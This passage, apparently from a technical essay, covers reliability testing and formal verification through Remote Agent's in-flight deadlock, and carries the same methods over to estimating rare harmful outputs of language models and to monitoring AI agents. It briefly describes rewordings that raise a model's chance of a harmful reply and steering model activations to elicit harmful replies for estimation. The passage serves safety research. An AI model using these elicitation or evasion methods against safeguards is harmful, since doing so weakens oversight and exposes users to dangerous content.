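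The deadlock surprised the team, but their testing had not ruled out a chance of such a failure as high as 18%. The true chance may have been much lower. To bring that upper limit below 1%, the team would have needed about 6,000 hours of testing without such a failure, or eight months of continuous running.

### Flying again with the bug

After the deadlock, the mission's managers turned down a patch, partly because they thought it was very unlikely to happen again in the next six hours. Whether they were right depends on which hours we use to estimate how often the deadlock happens.

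If we add the 20 flight hours to the 300 ground hours, there was one failure in 320 hours. That suggests a rate of 0.003 per hour and a 2% chance of a failure in the next six hours. If we count only the flight, there was one failure in 20 hours, which suggests a rate of 0.05 per hour and a 26% chance.

The calculations differ only in whether they treat ground hours as evidence about flight. If the deadlock was equally likely in any hour on the ground or in flight, a single failure in 320 hours had only a 6% chance of falling within the 20 flight hours. This is a reason to suspect that timing was different in flight, but one event is too little evidence to confirm that or to estimate the failure rate in flight precisely. Based on the flight hours alone, a 95% confidence interval for the chance of a failure in six hours runs from under 1% to about 67%.

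The clean run on Friday barely helps decide between the two estimates, because it had a 98% chance of happening if the lower estimate was right and a 74% chance if the higher one was.

The managers' decision is defensible even if the chance of a second deadlock was 26%. A second deadlock would have prevented the experiment from meeting some of its remaining objectives, but it would not have endangered the spacecraft. In addition, the patched program had run for at most ten hours. A program that runs for ten hours without failing could still have a failure rate of up to 0.3 per hour, which gives an 83% chance of failure in six hours.

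### Which runs count

The formula assumes that the runs are independent trials of one program, under the conditions it will meet in use. Remote Agent's tests did not fully meet any part of this assumption, and the bound loosens quickly as we leave out the less relevant runs:

| Clean runs counted | Approximate number | Failure rate allowed per run |
|---|---|---|
| All runs, as Muscettola counted them | 3,000 | 0.1% |
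| Formal runs that could exercise the executive | 1,800 | 0.2% |
| Such runs on a single release of the software | 300 | 1% |
| Formal runs with the real flight software | 32 | 9% |

Test runs are not independent when one largely repeats another. With the same inputs and seed, the planner repeats the same search, so a thousand such runs count as one test. The timing of the executive's threads varied between runs, but runs on the same platform shared a processor, a clock and a scheduler. The order of steps that caused the failure may not have occurred in any of them for the same reason.

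The team also changed the program between runs. Runs on an old release are good evidence about a loop that stayed the same, but weaker evidence about the release that flew.

A mismatch between test and deployment can make the bound useless, however large n is. Neither Earth Observing-1's faulty transceiver check nor Starliner's wrong clock could cause a failure in the ground simulations. The true failure rate in those simulations was zero, but that was not evidence of the rate in flight.

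Finally, the formula counts only the failures that the test oracle recognises.

### The case against testing for very low failure rates

Some software must be far more reliable than 300 clean hours can show. A common requirement for critical systems on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement isn't excessive. But they argue that nobody can confirm by testing that complex software meets it.

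Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion that year by calculating how long the tests would take. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight must be one in a billion, the average time to a failure is 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy of the system would wait over a million years on average to see a single failure, and testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years.

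Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could shorten testing by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before a system with ten inputs per second met the requirement. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining bugs rarely cause failures.

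Slow systems that engineers can test quickly are an exception. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing is enough. Remote Agent's planner was closer to this exception than its executive was, because it handled only a few requests per flight and ran much faster on workstations.

Littlewood and Strigini approach the problem with Bayesian statistics, which combine an observer's prior belief with the test results. For an observer who begins with no opinion about the failure rate, they derive a simple rule. After t₀ clean hours, the chance that the software survives another t hours is

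t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The software therefore has an even chance of running for as long again without failing. By this rule, Remote Agent has a 6% chance of failing in the next 20 hours after 300 hours without a failure. This is lower than the 18% above because the rule averages over all possible failure rates, while the bound uses the highest plausible one.

An observer with good reasons to trust the software can start from a stronger belief. But Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after a thousand hours of testing, the observer can conclude that the software will probably run for a million hours without failing only if they essentially believed it before the tests.

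They examine several possible grounds for such a belief and find each too weak:

- **A development method with a good record.** After n successes in n projects, the chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Even after ten successes, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the next product falls short.
- **Several versions written by separate teams.** If the versions failed independently, a vote among them would be extremely reliable. In experiments they tended to fail on the same difficult inputs.
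- **Mathematical proof.** A proof can contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description of the program rather than to the program in its real surroundings.

Combining these sources helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity, and that only a long run without failures afterwards can rule this out.

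Engineers can design the rest of the system so that the software need not be so reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that forbid engineers from assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability must come from separate safeguards, much as a simple shutdown command outside Remote Agent protected Deep Space 1.

### Replies that use other kinds of evidence

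Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and kept its main conclusion. They acknowledged that cheap computers now make very long simulated tests possible, but pointed out that doubts about the test harness and the oracle then matter more than the number of hours. Earth Observing-1's testers, for example, ran more than six simulated years in six months. If all six years had passed without a failure, the bound would have allowed at most one failure every two years, yet the mission had about 25 anomalies by July 2005.

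They would also now put more weight on the probability of perfection, meaning the probability that the software has no relevant fault. If a proof leaves engineers 99% sure that a loop can never deadlock, the chance of a deadlock is at most 1%, whether the software runs for 20 hours or 20 years. A bound on the failure rate gives less assurance the longer the software runs. At 0.01 failures per hour, the chance of a failure passes 99% after about 460 hours.

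This reasoning suits race conditions, because a critical section is either present where the code needs it or missing. However, the 99% figure is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property later turns out to be false.

Testers can also learn more from a small number of tests if they know how the program is structured. Remote Agent's testers chose start times around the boundaries in the plan's structure, and needed only 88 tests to estimate that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of start times. If they had run 88 tests at random times and seen no failures, they still could not have ruled out a failure rate of 3.4%.

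Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. This is compatible with the 1993 argument, since Littlewood and Strigini deny ever proposing a fixed numerical limit for all software. They say that what testers can show depends on the system and on how much evidence they can gather.

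### From one flight to a billion uses

Deep Space 1 flew one copy of Remote Agent for 35 hours. A language model may serve millions of people at once, so its developers need to know about much rarer failures. If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose the failure rate p is one in a million. In 3,000 tests, there is only a 0.3% chance of triggering the failure. In a million uses, there is a 63% chance that it occurs at least once, and in a billion uses we should expect it about a thousand times. People query language models billions of times a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million, testers would need to run 3 million tests without a failure.

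### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Many AI agents still fail often enough that ordinary tests can measure their failure rate. The usual score is the share of tasks that an agent completes in one attempt, which doesn't show whether it would complete the same task again. Researchers therefore also use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If an agent completes a task 90% of the time, its pass@8 is almost 100% but its pass^8 is 43%. Pass@k is appropriate when someone can check the attempts and keep the best one, but pass^k is the relevant measure for an agent that issues refunds without supervision.

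*Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites results from τ-bench, a simulated customer service test. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed 61% of the retail tasks in one attempt but only 25% in all eight attempts. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, the model would have completed only 2% in all eight. It must therefore have completed some tasks almost every time and others only rarely. When failures are concentrated in certain tasks, testers learn more from adding new tasks than from repeating the ones they have.

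In 23,392 runs, *Beyond pass@1* found that reliability fell faster than linearly as tasks became more complex. A constant risk at each step would not produce this pattern, because the chance of failure would then grow at most in proportion to the number of steps. Early mistakes may have made later steps riskier. But the study's measure of complexity also includes the type of task, so task length may not be the only cause.

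In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 general assistant tasks. They ran each task five times and gave it a consistency score of (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Because an agent that always fails gets a perfect score, consistency needs to be read alongside accuracy.

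Over those two years, accuracy rose much more than reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcomes varied between runs even though Rabanser and colleagues had turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' word choice wherever the settings allowed. Most models were robust to errors in a fifth of their tool calls, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

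These results cover common failures on two benchmarks, with one agent harness for each. For a single task, five clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. This figure comes from the exact formula, because the 3/n approximation is accurate only when the number of runs, n, is large. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for a related reason, that an average can hide a rare but disastrous action.

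### Estimating failures too rare to see

A pass-or-fail test discards information. Suppose that one query, or request to a model, has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of producing a harmful reply, while another has no chance at all. After a single reply to each, they will almost certainly look the same. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces the behaviour in question. They then use the riskiest queries in a small sample to predict the riskiest in a much larger one:

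1. Collect a sample of queries, typically 100 to 1,000, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least ψ. The line has the form log(share) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to predict the score of the riskiest query among n, and convert the score back to a probability.

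The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the largest values follow a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail forms a straight line on this scale.

With invented numbers, a forecast might look like this:

| Query | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest in 100 | 10⁻⁶ | Measured |
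| Riskiest in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
| Riskiest in 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2% | Forecast |
| Riskiest in 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7% | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent by a third. If a tester tried each of the first 1,000 queries once, none would be likely to produce the behaviour, but the trend among them points to a serious risk at larger scale.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some misses must have been very large. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they falsely reassure developers.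 The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues computed the probability of one particular harmful text, because sampling thousands of replies to every query takes a lot of computation. This method misses replies that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test with sampled replies, their predictions of when the riskiest query's probability of getting a harmful reply would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

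Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful reply with fewer samples. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the alteration. Suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful reply 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.001% of the time. Each time that reply appears in the samples, it counts as one ten-thousandth of a harmful reply.

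With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Five hundred ordinary samples would probably contain no harmful replies, which wouldn't rule out a rate as high as 0.6%. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. The model's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 replies to each, at least one was harmful for 74% of them.

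Importance sampling of this kind requires access to the model's internal workings. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's replies. It reaches a rare event in stages, for example by finding the prompts that produce the longest 10% of replies, then exploring similar prompts to find the longest 10% of those. Three such stages reach an event with a probability of one in a thousand. With as few as 200 evaluations, the researchers estimated how often models produced extremely long replies. However, they generated their prompts from random numbers with the help of a second model, and they caution that the results do not show how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

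### Where the forecasts break down

Jones and colleagues assume the queries in deployment come from the same source as those in the sample. But real users change their requests, especially when trying to get around a refusal. Angell and colleagues found that an innocent-looking rewording could raise the probability of a harmful reply from about one in 7 million to one in 700.

They also report accurate forecasts for unseen queries, but this was an easy test. They had 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and divided them at random into a sample and a simulated deployment, so for almost every unseen query, the sample contained other rewordings of the same request.

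A forecast also assumes that the trend among the riskiest queries continues. If a failure needs a trigger that no sampled query comes close to, such as an unusual combination of tool errors, the ten highest scores won't reflect it. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, but forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion in deployment spans six.

Most of this work concerns single replies rather than agents that act over many steps. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extends the forecasts to agents and trains them so that their worst cases are easier to predict from a small set of tasks. This makes failures easier to plan for, but they can still be severe.

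*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes OpenAI's work on the mismatch between test queries and real ones. The company takes past conversations with users, removes identifying details, and has a new model write the next reply. For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. AlgeriaTech News reports that the predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and some were off by close to tenfold.

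This makes the tests much more like real use, but outsiders can't easily repeat them because, according to OpenAI, laboratories usually cannot share private conversations. The method also relies on ordinary sampling, and AlgeriaTech News reports that it cannot reliably detect behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Misbehaviour just below that threshold could occur almost 5,000 times in a billion messages.

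## Could other methods have found the deadlock before flight?

The estimates so far apply to tests like those run on Remote Agent, which left the order of its threads to chance. Other methods search through the possible orders or choose them deliberately. Two years before the flight, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center tried one of these methods on part of Remote Agent's executive and found a mistake with the same structure as the one that later caused the deadlock.

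### Model checking by hand

A model checker looks for errors in every state that a model of a program can reach. The office example, in which Ana may miss Ben's bell on the way to her desk, is small enough to search by hand. Each state of the model records where both of them are in their routines:

| State | Ana | Ben | Possible next moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About to look | About to deliver | Ana looks (2), Ben delivers (3) |
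| 2 | Walking to her desk | About to deliver | Ana sits (4), Ben delivers (5) |
| 3 | About to look | About to ring | Ana looks (6), Ben rings (7) |
| 4 | Listening | About to deliver | Ben delivers (8) |
| 5 | Walking to her desk | About to ring | Ana sits (8), Ben rings (9) |
| 6 | Has the page | About to ring | Ben rings (10) |
| 7 | About to look | Waiting for the correction | Ana looks (10) |
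| 8 | Listening | About to ring | Ben rings (10) |
| 9 | Walking to her desk | Waiting for the correction | Ana sits (11) |
| 10 | Has the page | Waiting for the correction | Ana returns the corrected page (1) |
| 11 | Listening | Waiting for the correction | None |

The search starts at state 1 and follows every possible move. It keeps a list of the states it has visited, so it explores state 8 only once although two routes lead there, and it does not start over when state 10 leads back to state 1. State 11 has no next move, so it is a deadlock, and the model checker prints the route to it (1, 2, 5, 9, 11).

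The model contains no walking times, so the search finds state 11 just as easily however short Ana's walk is.

The search can also check the repair. If Ana holds the key while she walks, Ben cannot move in state 2, and states 5, 9 and 11 become unreachable. Each of the other eight states has a next move, which proves that the repaired model cannot deadlock.

Searching states also takes less computation than trying every order of steps. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, but all of these pass through only 121 combinations of positions.

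### The 1997 study

In April and May 1997, Havelund and colleagues applied the model checker SPIN to the executive's core services, about 3,000 lines of Lisp. SPIN reads models in its own language, Promela, so two researchers spent six weeks reducing the Lisp to a 500-line Promela model. Havelund and Visser, in *Program Model Checking as a New Trend*, recall that the Lisp was undocumented and hard to read. They found it harder to understand and translate the code than to decide what to leave out of the model.

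The model included the operations on a table of locks and left out most other details. A task that needed the camera on first had to lock the property "camera on" in this table, so that no other task could switch the camera off. A background program, the daemon, compared the table with a database of the spacecraft's actual state. If the camera turned off unexpectedly, the daemon had to interrupt the tasks that depended on it.

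With the engineers' help, the researchers wrote down two properties to check:

- A task releases all its locks before it ends.
- If a locked property stops being true, every task that relies on it ends, either by itself or because the daemon stops it.

SPIN found violations of both. The searches covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states, depending on the version of the model, and took at most 20 seconds each. The whole verification took about a week, compared with 12 person-weeks for building the model.

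The study found five errors. One broke the first rule, three broke the second, and the fifth only made some code run twice. In the error that broke the first rule, the daemon could interrupt a task that was releasing a lock, and the task would end with the lock still in place. The programmers had protected all their code against such interruptions except the code that released the lock.

One of the three violations of the second rule had the same structure as the flight deadlock. The daemon compared its event counters and went to sleep if there were no new events. If the camera turned off after the comparison but before the daemon was asleep, the daemon missed the signal, and tasks that needed the camera carried on without it.

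All five errors found in the model were also in the Lisp code. The executive's programmers said they would probably not have found them without model checking, and that one exposed a major design flaw. This is the best evidence that model checking could have caught the deadlock, because the researchers found the errors without a failure to explain or anyone telling them where to look.

The results also cast doubt on Garret's claim that the design of ESL, the executive's language, made race conditions impossible. Havelund and Visser describe the 3,000 lines as the code of ESL itself, and in 1997 that code contained four errors that depended on the order in which tasks ran.

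### Why the study did not prevent the failure

Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why their work did not prevent the deadlock in flight. They were evaluating a technology and were neither assigned to verify all of Remote Agent nor given the resources to do it. Also, a programmer wrote the faulty loop after the study had ended.

The second and more important reason is that the code containing the error did not exist yet in the spring of 1997, so the researchers could not have found the error then even if they had checked the whole executive. Someone would have had to repeat the check as the program changed. Modelling 3,000 lines took 12 person-weeks, so repeated checks were unrealistic for a team that produced a new release every six to eight weeks.

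An easier precaution was available, though. The study had identified a recognisable mistake, in which code compares a counter and then waits without a critical section around both steps. A programmer could have searched later versions of the executive for every place where a thread waits for an event and checked each one by eye. The published accounts mention no such search.

### The weekend exercise of May 1999

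After the deadlock, the Ames group offered to help. On the morning of Friday 21 May, the Remote Agent team gave them the executive's source code without saying where the error was, and challenged them to see how long formal methods would take to find it. The group decided to finish before the Remote Agent team returned on Monday, and the two had no contact in the meantime.

The group split into two teams. The front-end team read the code on Friday afternoon and extracted about 700 suspicious lines. On Saturday afternoon it handed them to the back-end team and explained the data structures, but did not say which lines it suspected. The back-end team spent most of its time understanding the code and then wrote a short Java model of two tasks. On Sunday morning, Java PathFinder translated the model into Promela, and SPIN reported the deadlock that had occurred in flight.

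This was quick work, but it was not a blind test of model checking, because Havelund and colleagues knew that the failure involved a "handshake", an exchange of signals between a planner process and an executive process. Members of both teams also noticed that the loop resembled the daemon from 1997. Havelund and Visser later wrote that the group had discovered the error through code review and used Java PathFinder to confirm it.

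The exercise therefore shows that a model checker can determine over a weekend whether a specific suspected error is real. It is much weaker evidence that the tool would have found the error in the whole executive without a hint. Still, the people reading the code recognised the pattern because a model checker had found it two years earlier.

A study for Honeywell came closer to a blind test. Honeywell's operating system for aircraft, DEOS, had an error that could let one program take processor time reserved for another, and testing had missed it. Honeywell asked the Ames group to find the error without saying what or where it was, and the group found it in three person-months. The group still had some help, because Honeywell had cut the 10,000-line system down to 1,500 lines that it knew were enough to show the error.

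### Three limits of model checking

The number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the program. Six threads with ten steps each have almost 1.8 million combinations of positions. Adding one counter with 256 possible values can raise that to over 450 million.

Remote Agent's event counters had no upper limit, so every signal could create a new state. In their Java model, Havelund and colleagues made the counter return to zero after two. A later version of Java PathFinder ran out of memory when it tried to search a Java version of the deadlock exhaustively. It found the deadlock within seconds when it gave priority to states in which more threads were blocked. But if a guided search finds no deadlocks, that does not prove the program is free of them.

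Simplifying the model keeps the search small but can remove errors. If the model contains two tasks, the search cannot find an error that needs three. The 1997 researchers chose what to leave out by informal reasoning and acknowledged that they might have lost errors. A model can also be simplified by allowing behavior that the program cannot produce, which preserves the errors but causes false alarms. Havelund and Visser observe that users complain more about false alarms than about a tool that reports nothing.

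The Ames group tried to make simplification safer with a tool that replaced the counters with true-or-false facts, such as whether a task's stored value equalled the event's counter. The loop depends only on such facts, so the exact numbers do not matter. The tool used automated logic to work out how each line of the program changed these facts, but an engineer still had to choose useful ones.

Finally, someone has to define what counts as an error. Model checkers such as SPIN look for deadlocks by default, so nobody would have had to specify the flight error. But the two rules about locks in 1997 came from engineers who knew the executive. Havelund and Visser found that software engineers had trouble stating requirements even in English, and that translating them into logic was easier.

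A model can also contain its author's mistakes about the world. If a model of Earth Observing-1 had contained a transceiver that always gave "on" readings, a search of every state would have missed the faulty condition, just as the simulator did. Fisher, Dennis and Webster acknowledge this limit in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*. They extended Java PathFinder to check decision-making programs written as explicit beliefs, goals and rules. Their method can prove that such a program never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe, but not that its beliefs are accurate, since nobody can write a perfect model of the world.

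Pecheur concludes that model checking is better at showing that programs are wrong than at showing they are right. A property that holds for four components may fail for five. Model checking also leaves out many details of the finished program, so he sees it as a complement to testing.

### Making translation cheaper

The Ames group built Java PathFinder because the translation from Lisp had taken so long. The first version translated Java programs into Promela and could handle up to about 2,000 lines. The second ran and searched compiled Java programs directly, and it successfully analysed 7,000 lines of code from a Mars rover. Havelund and Visser thought the 1997 study might have taken a single day with automatic translation, help with simplification and a programmer who knew the code.

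That estimate is optimistic, because automatic translation shifts some of the work to other steps. A tool keeps the irrelevant details that a human translator would drop, which makes the search larger. Someone also has to build an environment that supplies the model's inputs. In the DEOS study, building one that could trigger the error took two of the three person-months. In 1999, the tools for Java would not have helped directly, because Remote Agent was written in Lisp.

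The group also tried a method that needs only an ordinary test run. A race detector records which locks a thread holds when it uses shared data, and warns if two threads use the same data without a common lock, even if nothing went wrong in that run. Java PathFinder then concentrated on the threads named in these warnings and found the Remote Agent error in a Java translation.

This approach suits Remote Agent well because its ground tests had run the faulty loop thousands of times without a deadlock. Any of those runs might have produced a warning if a race detector for Lisp had been available.

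### Running the real program in a chosen order

Testers can also run the real program and control its thread scheduler. Pecheur called this "analytic testing" and planned to apply it to Remote Agent's diagnosis module. The test program would systematically try different thread orders and simulated faults. This avoids the errors people make when they write a simplified model. But running real code is much slower than searching a model, so the tests can cover only a few typical scenarios.

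A tool called VeriSoft already did this for C programs, and Microsoft's CHESS later did it for large concurrent programs. *Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs*, by Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues, describes how CHESS finds "Heisenbugs", which are bugs that are extremely hard to reproduce. Because CHESS chooses the order, it can also repeat an order that caused a failure. The Mars Pathfinder team lacked this ability when it saw a reset before landing and could not reproduce it.

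Trying every order in which threads can run is impossible for a large program. *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) describes how to choose orders at random and still guarantee a minimum chance of finding a bug.

The obvious random method is to toss a coin before each step to decide which thread runs. This works badly for some simple bugs. If a failure occurs only when one thread completes 20 steps before the other begins, the coin must come up the same way 20 times in a row, which happens about once in a million runs. The better method makes fewer random choices:

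1. Give each thread a random priority.
2. Choose a few random moments in the run.
3. Always run the thread with the highest priority that is able to continue. At each chosen moment, move the running thread to a low priority.

With two threads, this method makes the first thread complete its 20 steps before the other begins in half of all runs.

The number of random moments depends on the bug's depth, d, which is the smallest number of ordering conditions that are enough to cause the failure. A program with n threads and k steps in total then has at least this chance of revealing the bug in one run:

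1 / (n × kᵈ⁻¹)

The missed signal on Deep Space 1 has a depth of 2. Thread A must compare the counters before B signals, and B must signal before A starts to wait. Suppose a small test contains only these two threads and takes 1,000 steps, so n = 2, k = 1,000 and d = 2. The guaranteed chance per run is

1 / (2 × 1,000) = 1/2,000

The first factor is the one-in-two chance that A starts with the higher priority. The second is the one-in-a-thousand chance that the scheduler then lowers A's priority just after the comparison in the loop. If both happen, B signals before A is waiting, which causes the deadlock.

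At this rate, 3,000 runs have at least a 78% chance of finding the deadlock, and 6,000 runs have a 95% chance. Remote Agent's team ran its software about 3,000 times, but those runs involved the whole system and could take hours or days. A test of 1,000 steps takes a fraction of a second, so 6,000 of them would have taken little time.

This guarantee is more useful here than the bound of 3/n from n ordinary clean runs, which applies only if the threads take turns in the tests the same way they will in flight. The guarantee does not depend on how often the fatal order occurs naturally, so a faster processor or a different clock does not weaken it.

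However, the guarantee weakens quickly as the test grows. With ten threads and a million steps, the guaranteed chance of finding the same bug is only one in 10 million. Burckhardt and colleagues reduce k, the number of steps, by counting only those through which threads can affect each other. Testers must still supply inputs that make the program execute the faulty code. For Remote Agent, the method would have worked best on a small test of the signalling between the two threads, but nobody wrote one.

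Actual results can be much better than the guarantee, because there are often several ways to trigger the same bug. Burckhardt and colleagues compared their scheduler with running programs under heavy load and with inserting random delays. These are the results for three bugs of depth 2:

| Program | Found per run under heavy load | With random delays | With random priorities | Guaranteed minimum |
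|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBZIP2, a file compression tool | 0 | 0 | 70% | 0.01% |
| Dryad, part of a data-processing system | 0 | 0 | 16% | 0.002% |
| A queue for sharing work between threads | 0 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.03% |

A million runs under heavy load revealed none of these three bugs. Adding random delays, which would have been the simplest improvement to Remote Agent's tests, revealed only one. Random delays might have revealed the deadlock, but testers could not have relied on them to do so.

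### Simulating everything from one seed

Controlling threads does not help with lost messages or failed disks, so developers of some distributed databases, including FoundationDB, control the program's whole environment. In this method, called deterministic simulation, they run all the database's machines inside one process, with a simulated network, disks and clock. A random number generator decides when messages arrive and when machines crash. If a run fails, the developers can repeat it exactly by starting the generator from the same seed.

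Remote Agent's testers already used seeds to repeat the planner's searches. Deterministic simulation extends this repeatability to everything that can vary during a run. Such a simulator, dropping messages at random, would probably have produced many lost confirmations like the one on the Friday of the flight, along with their consequences.

To find the deadlock, the simulation would also have had to control the switches between the executive's threads. Developers usually design a program for this from the start, because any clock or thread outside the simulator's control makes it impossible to repeat a run exactly. Simulated devices can also be wrong, as the simulated transceiver for Earth Observing-1 was, and running the simulation with more random seeds does not correct these errors.

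### An aircraft model in 2024

NASA researchers were still writing SPIN models by hand in 2024. In *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, Humphrey and Muñoz studied ICAROUS, a NASA prototype that helps pilotless aircraft avoid other traffic and stay out of forbidden areas. Its decision-making module uses handlers, pieces of code that run when certain conditions hold. The handler that should have started the flight plan after takeoff never ran by itself, and the developers had added code to start it manually.

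The researchers modelled three components and left out details such as exact waypoint positions. In the first search, the simulated aircraft took off and then did nothing forever. The handler was waiting for the mission's status to change to "flight", but no code ever changed it.

Correcting this revealed another fault, in which the handler repeatedly set the same flight plan. After correcting that, the researchers found that the handler skipped its closing steps when the landing handler interrupted it. After a third correction, the model satisfied all the properties they were checking.

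They then made the same changes in an experimental version of the real software, which passed 43 of its 44 integration tests. The remaining test involved the traffic monitor, which the model did not include. Although the proof was valid for the model, it did not guarantee that the repair would work in the complete system.

State explosion also remained a problem. SPIN could check that the aircraft reached the last two waypoints in order, but it could not finish the search when the property covered all the waypoints in a six-waypoint plan, even with much more memory.

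The study doesn't test whether SPIN can now find a race condition in software of this size, because the modelled version of ICAROUS runs in a single thread. Humphrey and Muñoz left the multithreaded version for future work. They report that its integration tests occasionally fail because of differences in the order in which its threads run.

### Proofs written by a language model

The largest recent change is in the effort that mathematical proof requires. In 1997, the Ames researchers considered using a theorem prover, a program that helps people build formal proofs, but decided it would take too long for a project of a few months. Proofs of real software have often taken years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the example of the operating system kernel seL4, whose proof took 20 person-years.

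In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that the language model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

The work began with fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzz tests try only some of the possible inputs, while a proof covers every input up to a set size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives that size as 64 MB. Each proof shows that the program exits normally on any smaller input, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

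People could not read 180 million lines of proof, but they don't need to, because a small program called a proof checker tests every step. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that this makes proofs an ideal task for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker does not test whether the proved statement is the one that users need, so people still have to read the statement.

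These proofs apply to the compiled program, so they avoid one weakness of the 1997 study, the need to rewrite the program as a simplified model. They still rely on a model of the computer, in this case a RISC-V processor running Linux.

The effort of modelling was the main obstacle to repeating the 1997 check on each release of Remote Agent, and language models could plausibly now do much of that work. But the October proofs are not evidence that they can do it for race conditions, because the test programs were single-threaded. A proof that Remote Agent's executive could not deadlock would have to cover every order in which its threads could run, and would depend on an accurate description of how the Lisp scheduler switched between them.

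## Do AI agents fail on rare paths in comparable ways?

An AI agent is partly ordinary software, which can deadlock or miss a signal just as Remote Agent did. The rest of its behavior comes from a language model, which differs from an onboard planner in ways that matter for testing.

### How the parts correspond

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records to a new server. The language model plans the steps, as Remote Agent's planner planned the turns and pictures needed to find the spacecraft's orbit. The harness runs the commands the model requests and returns the results, so it does the job of Remote Agent's executive. Monitors check the commands and results for signs of trouble. Their nearest equivalent is Remote Agent's diagnosis module, which compared sensor readings with the effects it predicted. Access permissions limit the agent whatever the model requests, much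 like the fault protection in a spacecraft's original flight software.

The comparison is inexact in places. Remote Agent's planner completed a plan before the executive began to carry it out, whereas a language model typically chooses a step, reads the result and then chooses another. The model therefore makes some choices that the executive made on Deep Space 1, such as whether to repeat a failed command. Testers also cannot check a complete plan before anything runs.

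Monitors for AI agents have less information than the diagnosis module did. The module had an explicit model of each device and could suggest a repair. A monitor is often another language model that has a description of forbidden conduct but no list of expected readings.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An engineer can open Remote Agent's domain model and read that thrusting uses 2,416 watts. A language model has no such file, because its information about servers and customers is spread across billions of numbers that nobody can review line by line. Developers of agents therefore can't use several of the planner teams' best methods: having experts correct the domain model's entries, checking each plan against every constraint, and using the domain model's structure to find the start times at which plans change.

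A planner also never returns a plan that breaks a rule in its domain model, unless its engine has a bug. Instructions to a language model make some actions less likely but don't rule them out.

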